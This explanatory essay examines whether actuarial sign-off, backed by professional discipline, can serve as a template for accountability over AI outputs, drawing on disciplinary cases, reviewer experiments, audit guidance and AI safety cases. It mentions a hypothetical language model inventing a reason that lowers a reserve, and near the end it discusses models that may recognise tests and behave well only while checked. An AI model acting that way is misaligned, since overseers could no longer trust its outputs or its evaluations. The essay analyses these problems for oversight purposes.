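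That reform still rests on an agreement between the two bodies. The government had planned to put the regulation of actuaries into law, but decided in late 2025 not to, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Professional standards*. The IFoA welcomed the decision because it feared higher costs and a heavier regulatory burden. Equitable's history is a reason to be less positive about it, because its actuaries had signed the required documents year after year and colleagues' complaints did not stop the problem from growing.

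### Actuaries who relied on other people's work

Professional bodies have punished actuaries for relying carelessly on other people's work. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) suspended Sing W. Lee for a year from 12 August 2026 over a valuation of retired workers' medical and life insurance. Lee doubted his own qualifications but copied a deficient two-page template from a retired employee who was not an actuary. He treated four months of prescription drug claims as a full year's cost. He assumed that 50% of retirees would cover a spouse, although his own report put the actual figure at 61%, and the lower assumption reduced the estimated liability. He did not read the relevant standards before starting or after hearing about the errors.

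The American Academy of Actuaries (2018) publicly reprimanded Timothy Sharpe over a 2011 valuation of retirement benefits for the village of Melrose Park, Illinois. Sharpe had used health insurance premium rates from a third party without saying so or disclosing whether he had checked that they were reasonable. He had also failed to confirm whether the rates included dental and vision benefits.

Lee copied a template that he could have read and corrected, and Sharpe could have asked what the premiums covered. Neither actuary got into trouble merely for using someone else's work. An actuary who used the driving score without asking what the vendor designed it to predict would make much the same mistake as Sharpe.

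In a third case, the American Academy of Actuaries (2025) reprimanded Jeffrey Smith over reserve opinions for a short-term care product. Its reasons included a lack of appropriate tests for reasonableness, poor documentation and a failure to disclose the limits of his analysis. A disciplinary committee can judge all of these without examining a vendor's code.

### Why there may be no machine learning cases

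The case summaries that the UK profession published for the year to May 2025 don't mention machine learning, and neither do the three US notices. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Accountability* lists 40 earlier public sanctions since 1975, but gives only names, dates and penalties, so it doesn't show whether any of them involved machine learning. It also leaves out cases that ended in counselling.

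Even if there has never been a machine learning case, that is weak evidence that actuaries use such models well. The ABCD has recommended public discipline 54 times in 34 years. If one actuarial job in twenty relied on a machine learning model, and such jobs led to discipline as often as the rest, there would be one machine learning case every 12 or 13 years. Cases also take a long time. Sharpe's reprimand came about seven years after the valuation year, so a model that an insurer adopted in 2024 might not lead to a published penalty until the 2030s.

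Opacity probably makes complaints less likely too. Other actuaries made 17 of the 23 complaints the IFoA received in the year to May 2024. They can spot a bad assumption in a published report but have little chance of spotting a flaw in a vendor's secret score. Customers affected by such a flaw see only a higher price. Still, the absence of cases is some evidence against failures so frequent and obvious that colleagues could not ignore them.

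### Lawsuits and vendor contracts

A client can sue an actuary, or more often the actuary's firm, for breach of contract or professional negligence. The client generally has to prove that the work fell below the standard of a reasonably careful actuary and that this caused a loss. The sums can be far larger than any disciplinary fine. In 2010 the consulting firm Mercer agreed to pay $500 million to settle a lawsuit by Alaska, which alleged that actuarial errors had left the state's retirement funds short of money.

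People other than the client find it harder to sue the actuary. US states differ, but claimants usually have to show that the actuary knew they, or a small group that included them, would rely on the work. Naming the intended users in a report therefore also helps limit who can claim. Drivers who paid too much would more naturally sue the insurer, but many US courts refuse to award damages over a rate properly filed with the regulator.

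In the running case, the actuary's client is also their employer, the insurer. The insurer could dismiss the actuary but would have little reason to sue someone who could never repay the loss. A reliance statement would matter more if the insurer had hired a consultant. ASOP No. 41 lets an actuary disclaim responsibility for some methods that another party selected. If the consultant had stated in the report that the insurer chose the score and that nobody had reviewed its design, the insurer would struggle to blame the consultant for a flaw in that design. The statement would not help a consultant who put the 1.30 multiplier in the wrong row of the table.

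The insurer might then turn to the vendor, but their contract probably limits what the insurer can recover. Software contracts often exclude lost profits and cap the seller's liability at one year's fees. Suppose the score costs $200,000 a year and a faulty update leads the insurer to undercharge drivers by $5 million. Under such a cap, the vendor would owe at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss. Because the consultant has disclaimed responsibility for the design, the insurer would bear the rest. A higher cap for losses caused by unannounced updates would have protected it better, though a small insurer may not be able to negotiate one.

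### Experiments on checking a computer's advice

Reviewers are supposed to prevent the damage that disciplinary bodies and courts deal with afterwards. Most experiments on how well people review algorithmic advice come from outside insurance, and medicine is especially well studied.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

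| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Training in the use of AI doesn't fully prevent such errors either. In a 2025 randomised trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose a set of cases with a chatbot's advice. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

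Showing reviewers how a model works can make them worse at correcting its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Participants who could see a simple model's coefficients were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's unusual features. An actuary looking at forty partial dependence plots could be distracted in the same way.

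Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a fairly small effect. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI usually improved the result, but when the AI was better, people tended to make the result worse by overruling good advice or following bad advice.

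This roughly indicates where an actuary's judgement is useful. The actuary is unlikely to beat boosted trees at predicting claims from thousands of driving records, and should be slow to adjust individual scores by hand. But the actuary may know facts missing from the model's data, such as that phones record bus journeys or that a new law has changed the cost of injury claims.

Actuaries also have some advantages over the people in these experiments. A pricing actuary may spend weeks on one model and can compare its predictions with thousands of claims. A hold-out test catches a badly calibrated score band even if the actuary trusts the vendor completely. The experiments are more worrying when the reviewer mainly judges whether an answer looks right, as when reading a chatbot's draft report or a reserve estimate for claims that will take twenty years to settle.

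In *A human in the loop*, Tom Durkin, who leads insurance consulting at the UK firm LCP, proposes testing reviewers by checking whether they spot known errors in test cases. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors and its reviewers find 14, or 70%. If the same reviewers found seven genuine errors in this year's models, a simple estimate is that the models contained ten and that three remain. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Even so, few firms could now give any estimate of how many errors their reviewers miss.

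### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Some reviewers have almost no time to consider each claim. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused payment for more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken the doctors a combined 25,000 hours instead of about 100.

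The system, called PxDx, is much simpler than machine learning. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis, and software flags claims that do not match. According to former employees, company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. She also signed the letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna upheld the refusal on appeal, but an outside reviewer later found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

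Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. ProPublica reported that when a member of Congress asked about the system, Cigna welcomed the chance to explain it to regulators and correct what it considered mischaracterisations.

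Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it failed to examine insurance claims individually, as state law requires. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits and allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

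In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, Cigna and the two remaining named plaintiffs proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, but the court had not decided whether the reviews were lawful. The trial was set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

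Colorado's rule that a health care provider must be responsible for certain denials would not have covered these denials, because it applies to care that a patient has requested or is receiving. A regulator could learn more from how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software, since a reviewer who approves 60,000 denials a month and overrules none adds only their name to the decisions.

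### Can people judge models they have never built?

Senior actuaries learned to question models partly by building them. Philip Natoli, chief actuary of the US small-business insurer ERGO NEXT, spent his early career building and rebuilding reserve models in spreadsheets. In *Actuaries face an AI reckoning* (Davis, 2026), he said that an AI agent had recently produced a reserve study from a dataset in seconds, but that the actuary must still answer for each analysis, however many AI produces. Durkin asks whether actuaries who spend their early years reviewing AI-built models will gain the experience to challenge them.

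Neither offers data, and there is little direct evidence about actuaries, so the best evidence comes from other skilled jobs. In a randomised experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) of the AI company Anthropic had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it is weak evidence about the effect of several years' work.

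Experienced people may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

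Actuaries stopped doing most calculations by hand decades ago, and few people think that made them worse at their jobs. Someone who has never inverted a matrix can still use a GLM well. But a junior who fits a GLM with software still has to choose the variables and find the cause of any strange coefficient, and an AI agent could now do that work. A junior who has never done it could still meet the US qualification rules, which require years of relevant experience but don't count how many models someone has built.

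Employers can deal with some of this cheaply. For example, an insurer can ask a junior actuary to build the benchmark GLM for a driving score without an AI agent. This tests the vendor's product and shows the actuary firsthand how a pricing model goes wrong.

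## Can actuarial sign-off serve as a template for other AI outputs?

An insurer can copy most of actuarial sign-off for an AI tool that does one defined job, such as drafting a standard memo or writing code for a known calculation. The method doesn't work for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list all its uses, let alone test each one.

### The parts of a sign-off

| Part | Why it matters | Where US actuaries get it |
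|---|---|---|
| A qualified, named person | Users know whom to question, and that person can refuse | Code of Professional Conduct; the Academy's qualification standards |
| A stated purpose and intended user | Nobody can claim support for another use | ASOP Nos. 41 and 56 |
| A minimum of understanding | The signatory can spot a use that does not suit the model | ASOP No. 56 |
| Tests | The statement rests on evidence | ASOP No. 56 |
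| Disclosed reliance and limits | Users can see what nobody checked | ASOP Nos. 23, 41 and 56 |
| A record another expert could check | Someone can find a mistake later | ASOP No. 41 |
| A body that can punish | A careless signature has a cost | The ABCD and the membership organisations |

Most parts of actuarial sign-off are easy to copy, since any company can create a form with spaces for the signer's name and the intended purpose. Professional discipline is harder to copy, because most people who build AI systems don't answer to a professional body.

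The purpose line matters because a gap between a model's purpose and its use can do more damage than a weak test. Martin Melconian, who runs the consultancy Globebyte, gives a well-known example in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. US health systems used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. It accurately predicted each patient's future costs, but the aim was to find the sickest people. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses and so had cost less. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same high risk score, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, and would have made up 46.5% if it had targeted need. A signatory who had to write "predicts cost, used to find illness" on one line would have had a fair chance of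 noticing the mismatch.

### A one-page sign-off for the driving score

This form covers the running case, with invented details. It has an extra line for expiry because a vendor can change its software the day after the actuary signs.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Signatory | [Name], member of the American Academy of Actuaries, qualified in US car insurance pricing |
| 2. Work covered | Factors of 0.85 to 1.30 for the Vendor's driving score, version 4.2, and the resulting rates |
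| 3. Purpose and users | Pricing car policies in one state from 1 March 2027, for the Company's pricing committee and the state insurance department. Not for refusing or cancelling policies, or for handling claims |
| 4. Understanding | Boosted trees predict how often a driver will claim. The signatory does not know how much each input contributes to an individual score |
| 5. Tests | On 2025 claims, actual costs were within 6% of predicted costs in each of five score bands. For 48,000 drivers, the score changed the average premium of each estimated racial group by less than 2% |
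| 6. Reliance | The Vendor chose the data, variables and method, and nobody at the Company has reviewed them. The Vendor states that it did not train the model on the 2025 claims |
| 7. Limits | Few drivers in the test cover under 3,000 miles a year. The worst band has too few Hispanic drivers to support a conclusion. Phones may record journeys as a passenger |
| 8. Expiry | 29 February 2028, or at once if the Vendor changes the version or the worst band grows from 10% to more than 13% of drivers |
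| 9. Record | The pricing archive holds the data, code, results and Vendor's letters. A second actuary has repeated the tests from these files |
| 10. Accountability | The signatory answers to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline. The Company answers to the state and its policyholders |

Lines 4 and 6 show how much the company doesn't know. The pricing committee may decide that the tests on line 5 make up for these gaps, but it can no longer overlook them. Line 8 gives the actuary a reason to ask the vendor for notice of updates, because otherwise the signature could lapse without anyone knowing. Going back to the old rating table may require a new filing, so the actuary should prepare one in advance.

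The state's certification has no such expiry line. The form would be a supporting document for the certification and could not change the actuary's legal duties.

### A reserving memo drafted by a language model

The signatory faces a different problem with language models, because their text is easy to read but may still be wrong. Dave Dillon, president of the Society of Actuaries, tells executives in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) to treat AI as "a tool, not an author of record".

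Suppose an actuary calculates a reserve in a spreadsheet and asks a language model to draft the memo. The insurer has paid $30 million on injury claims from 2025. In earlier years it had paid half the final cost by this stage, so the chain ladder method gives a total of $60 million and a reserve of $30 million. The model's draft includes a statement that the claims department has started paying faster, so 60% of the final cost has probably been paid. On that basis the total would be $50 million and the reserve $20 million. If the claims department has changed nothing, the model has invented an explanation that lowers the reserve by $10 million and that a reserving actuary might well have written.

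The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms, lists five faults in language models' output: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. The actuary can catch most invented facts by tracing each figure to the spreadsheet and each explanation to a person or document. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has nothing to trace. If a court ruling has just raised injury awards and the draft leaves it out, every sentence in the memo may still be true. The actuary can reduce this risk by listing what the memo must cover before reading the draft.

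The line on understanding is easier to fill in for the memo than for the driving score. The actuary doesn't need to know how the network chose its words, only whether each statement in the memo is true and sufficient. The Financial Reporting Council's *AI in audit* (2025) similarly allows that an auditor who checks all of a research tool's output against the sources it cites may need to document less about the tool.

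An insurer can run a hold-out test on a task it repeats, but not on a single memo. In the May bulletin, Simon Hatzesberger of Deloitte and Iris Nonneman of the Dutch insurer Achmea asked five language models to extract figures from the 2025 annual reports of AXA, Generali and Zurich. They had already found the 45 correct values by hand, and they ran each task 20 times. All five models got the solvency ratios and discount rates right every time. On financial strength ratings, two models were right every time, but the weakest, GPT-4.1 mini, was right 66.7% of the time. Smaller models sometimes confused a holding company's rating with that of its insurance subsidiaries.

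Running a task 20 times helps to find unstable answers, but a model that misread the same insurer's report every time would be stable and still score 66.7%. The test could measure accuracy because somebody already knew the right answers.

The actuary has much less to go on if the language model also chose the reserving method. Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel, of the company PredicTri, point out in the same bulletin that the true cost of claims emerges only years later, so most checks of a reserve test whether it is plausible. They suggest running a machine learning model beside the usual process as a second opinion and investigating any large difference, which is a good use of the model. They also suggest that agreement may reduce the need for review. That is riskier, because both methods start from the same claims history. If a new law is about to raise awards, neither estimate will reflect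 it.

### Code written by an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent writes a program that applies the insurer's filed rating table to each customer. This is the easiest of the three cases to test, because the program gives the same premium for the same customer every time, even if the agent that wrote it was unpredictable. The actuary can also calculate thousands of premiums separately and require the program's results to match exactly.

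The choice of test customers still matters. In the toy rating table, the 20% surcharge for high mileage starts above 15,000 miles. If the agent's code puts drivers at exactly 15,000 miles in the higher group, they pay $720 instead of $600. A tester who generates 10,000 imaginary drivers, each with a random whole number of miles from 1 to 30,000, has only about a 28% chance of including one such driver. Real customers often give round numbers, so the error could affect thousands of them. Testing the boundaries, or running last year's customers through the program, would expose it.

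The agent could also write the tests, but if it misread the filed table when writing the program, it may repeat the mistake in the tests. The actuary should therefore derive the expected premiums from the filing without the agent's help.

An agent can also do the analysis itself, as Mark Spong describes in an essay featured in the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's July bulletin. In a study of death rates, the agent explored the data, wrote and ran code, tested hypotheses, built models and drafted the report, while Spong supplied oversight and judgement.

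A signatory for that kind of work needs to know what the agent tried and discarded. If an agent tests 40 variables that have nothing to do with death rates, each at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will look significant. A report that mentions only the significant ones would look convincing. The record on line 9 should therefore include every model and hypothesis the agent tested, which the software can log automatically.

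In *Control, Collaboration, Augmentation* (2026), Dave Ingram and Yukki Yeung suggest specifying the agent's process in advance. They compare this to a manager telling a trainee which steps to follow, instead of asking at the end what the trainee did. For the mortality study, the actuary could fix the list of variables, the hold-out data and the test of success before the agent starts. The agent would have less freedom to discover things, but the signatory would know what the p-values mean.

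The same form fits the three pieces of work unevenly:

| Line | Driving score | Reserving memo | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding | Only in outline | Yes, for the memo's content | Yes, if someone reads the code |
| Tests | Yes, against claims | Facts yes; omissions and judgement only by expert reading | Yes, against separately calculated premiums |
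| Reliance and limits | Yes | Yes: the model, its version and its known faults | Yes: the agent, its version and any outside code |
| Expiry | Only with notice from the vendor | The memo's valuation date | Any change to the code or rating table |
| Record | Not the vendor's part | Sources, instructions, drafts and edits, but the model may not produce the same draft again | Yes, another expert can rerun it exactly |
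| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Only if the signatory belongs to a profession that can discipline members |

Most of the gaps in the first column exist because of secrecy, so a cooperative vendor could fill them. The memo's gaps would remain even if the developer published every detail of the language model.

### What sign-off depends on

Actuarial sign-off works only under certain conditions, and car insurance pricing meets them unusually well. The output is a single number, so an actuary can state that a price was 6% too low and add up the errors over thousands of customers. A chatbot's answer about a divorce has no equivalent measure. Two lawyers might disagree about whether it was wrong, and a good answer for one person could be a bad one for another.

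Insurers can test a model on thousands of past claims from customers much like the new ones. Developers of general-purpose AI also test it on questions with known answers, but users will ask many things that nobody thought to test. If experts check a sample of 3,000 of an assistant's answers and find no serious errors, a standard statistical rule lets the developer be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. For an assistant that answers a million questions a day, that still allows up to 1,000 serious errors a day. The estimate holds only while people keep asking the same mix of questions.

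A bad car insurance price becomes apparent within a year or two, when claims come in higher or lower than expected. Someone who follows a chatbot's poor pension advice may not discover the mistake for decades, and the developer may never discover it. In his summary of the government report on monitoring AI systems, Dale Hall notes that organisations often lack reliable "ground truth" once a system is in use. Actuaries have the same difficulty with injury claims that settle slowly.

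An actuary's refusal to sign also has some legal force, because some states require a signed certification with the rates. No general law requires anyone to sign before a company releases a chatbot, so an employee's refusal would not stop the release. Licensed professions partly fill this gap. For example, a doctor who uses an AI assistant to draft a prescription must still sign it.

Volume also makes actuarial sign-off hard to extend to language models. An actuary signs a rating plan once, and the insurer can use it to quote a million prices, because the plan is a fixed rule that the actuary has tested across the kinds of customer it will cover. Nobody can test a language model across every question it may receive, and its answer to the same question can vary. Approving each answer instead would take far too long, since reviewing a million answers a day at two minutes each would take about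 33,000 hours, the work of more than 4,000 full-time staff.

Narrowing the use restores several of these conditions. An insurer that uses a language model only to extract solvency ratios from annual reports can repeat the task and check the numerical output against known answers. It could reasonably ask someone to sign off on that use, but the signature would provide no assurance about the same model's answers to customers.

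### Audit, safety cases and outside review

Auditors face a similar problem, since a named auditor signs a UK company's audit report on the firm's behalf. The Financial Reporting Council's 2025 guidance divides the paperwork between the firm and the team on each audit. The firm keeps a central record of what a tool does, when staff may use it, how the firm tested it and how it explains its results. The team records which version it used, why the tool suited this audit and what it did with the output.

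The guidance includes an invented example of a tool that searches a retailer's ledger for possibly fraudulent entries. The tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of day. The team finds that the values are correct and suspects that the problem may lie in similar entries the tool did not flag. It checks those and finds that their descriptions were recorded wrongly. The team finds this error only because the firm's method requires it to understand why the tool flagged each entry.

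When a vendor will not share information, the FRC accepts that a firm may rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended. The actuary in the running case has no such assurance, although the insurer could ask the vendor to pay for a review. The FRC also defines explainability by how well people can understand a tool's behaviour, not its inner workings, so approximate explanations may be enough. This standard is weaker than it may appear, because such explanations can vary considerably from one run to the next.

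The FRC's 2026 guidance covers generative AI and agents. Its most useful idea for other fields is that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, not in general. Defining the use broadly means fewer certifications but more work on each. If auditors can write their own instructions to the tool, the firm's central tests provide less confidence and the auditors may need to review the results more closely. The guidance also lets a firm tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes safer. Suppose 50 of a company's 500,000 ledger entries are fraudulent. A random sample of 60 has about a 0.6% chance of including one. A tool that examines every entry and flags most of the 50 would be a great improvement, even if it also flagged many honest ones.

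This approach is still largely untried. GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human* notes that the FRC's guidance describes emerging good practice and is not a response to known audit failures.

AI developers have begun to use a different form of assurance, the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in older industries, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.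 By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was using safety cases and requiring a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. The company makes eight numbered claims about the danger that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own, and lists the limitations of its argument. One claim is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The company concludes only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each of four supporting arguments.

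Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one only if they do not fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous model in five. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in 25. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well during both checks, the two checks together may still miss one in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An insurer would try to estimate this dependence from past losses, but there are no past catastrophes caused by AI.

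METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did the outside review of that report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication but did neither, and they made only minor changes after its comments.

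METR had much more access for its November review of another section, on AI that speeds up AI research. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of a driving-score vendor's accuracy summary never see this kind of public disagreement from an outsider with better access.

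| | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Who can punish a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial sign-off | A named actuary | A figure for a stated purpose | Professional bodies; courts |
| Audit with AI tools | A named auditor, for a firm | A company's accounts | The FRC; courts |
| Safety case | The AI company | A training run or release | Usually nobody outside the company, unless a law requires the case |
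| METR's review | Named reviewers or METR | Whether the company's argument holds up | Nobody; METR's reputation is at stake |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the law would bar an auditor with comparable conflicts from the work. Anthropic has promised evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of its own employees, but Gyges objects that the company could withdraw any authority it grants.

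The complaint about authority is stronger than the one about independence. The actuary in the running case works for the insurer and is much less independent than METR. The actuary's signature is worth something because the professional body and the state both have powers that the insurer cannot revoke. METR has no such backing, so its main power is to publish its disagreement, and in October it needed Anthropic's permission to do so.

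AI developers could directly copy the timing of actuarial sign-off. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes periodically assessing a whole company as much more promising, for risks from misalignment, than assessing one model when it goes on sale. An insurer's yearly reserve opinion similarly covers all the insurer's claims, including those on policies it no longer sells.

### Blame, paperwork and volume

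The argument for a professional signature starts from the fact that a professional body can sanction an actuary who signs off on work based on an algorithm but cannot sanction the algorithm, as The Actuary Magazine's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026) points out. Ingram and Yeung conclude that AI cannot be the one to decide. A named person also has a reason to ask awkward questions before release, while a company in a hurry may not. To complete line 6, for example, the actuary has to find out whether anybody reviewed the vendor's data.

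The signature can also put the blame on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human nearest to a system absorbs the blame for its failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the running case, the vendor chose the data and management approved the contract, but the visible signature is the actuary's. A form that separates what the actuary did from what the vendor did gives some protection, as does an expiry line. Companies should not ask junior employees to sign for an AI system under pressure from a manager, because these employees lack both a professional body like the actuary's and a law that gives their refusal legal effect.

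Another worry is excess paperwork. In February 2026 the Cyber Risk Institute, a financial industry group, and its partners published a framework for managing AI risk, which the mathematician Vajira Manathunga summarises in the May bulletin. Of its 230 control objectives, 81 concern governance and 59 measurement. A firm could meet most of the governance objectives with policies and meeting minutes before measuring any errors. Melconian warns that teams that spread their effort evenly over such lists burn out before they produce anything useful. The Financial Reporting Council warns auditors that excess documentation takes time away from improving audits.

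Shorter forms help only if some of the answers can be shown to be false, such as "actual costs were within 6% of predicted costs in each band" rather than "we validated the model". A regulator could require every sign-off to include at least one numerical test, the result that would have led the signatory to refuse to sign, and a second person's attempt to repeat the test. This would be harder to fake than a policy document, although a determined insurer could still choose an easy test.

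The volume of answers is the hardest objection to overcome in extending sign-off to open-ended uses. Having a professional sign every answer is too expensive, and a signature on the whole system covers uses that nobody has tested. For open-ended uses, it makes more sense to hold the company responsible than to look for someone to sign.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove that it was careless. Someone hurt by a chatbot's advice would not have to show how the model works or which engineer made a mistake. A company that gives more answers also carries more of the risk. If one answer in 100,000 causes a loss of $5,000, the expected cost is five cents an answer, and the company can compare that with the price of better checks. But the injured person would still have to show that the answer led to the loss, and a company cannot pay for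 a disaster that costs more than it owns. Strict liability therefore suits frequent, measurable harm much better than rare catastrophes, which need checks before release.

Licensed AI auditors could do some of that checking. The state could revoke a careless auditor's licence, which would give auditors a reason to be thorough. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Auditors paid by the companies they review would still have a reason to be lenient, so the licensing body would need to inspect their work rather than wait for complaints.

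Requiring vendors to disclose would help most with the driving score. The vendor could keep its code secret but would have to tell every buyer what it designed the score to predict, what data it trained on, where the score performs badly and when the version changes. The actuary could then fill most of the gaps on lines 4 and 6, and line 8 would work as intended.

With that duty in place, a fair division of liability would make the insurer repay drivers overcharged because of a faulty score, without requiring them to prove fault. The insurer could recover the money from a vendor that had withheld or misstated something it had to disclose. The actuary would be responsible for the tests and the accuracy of the form, but not for a flaw the vendor had hidden.
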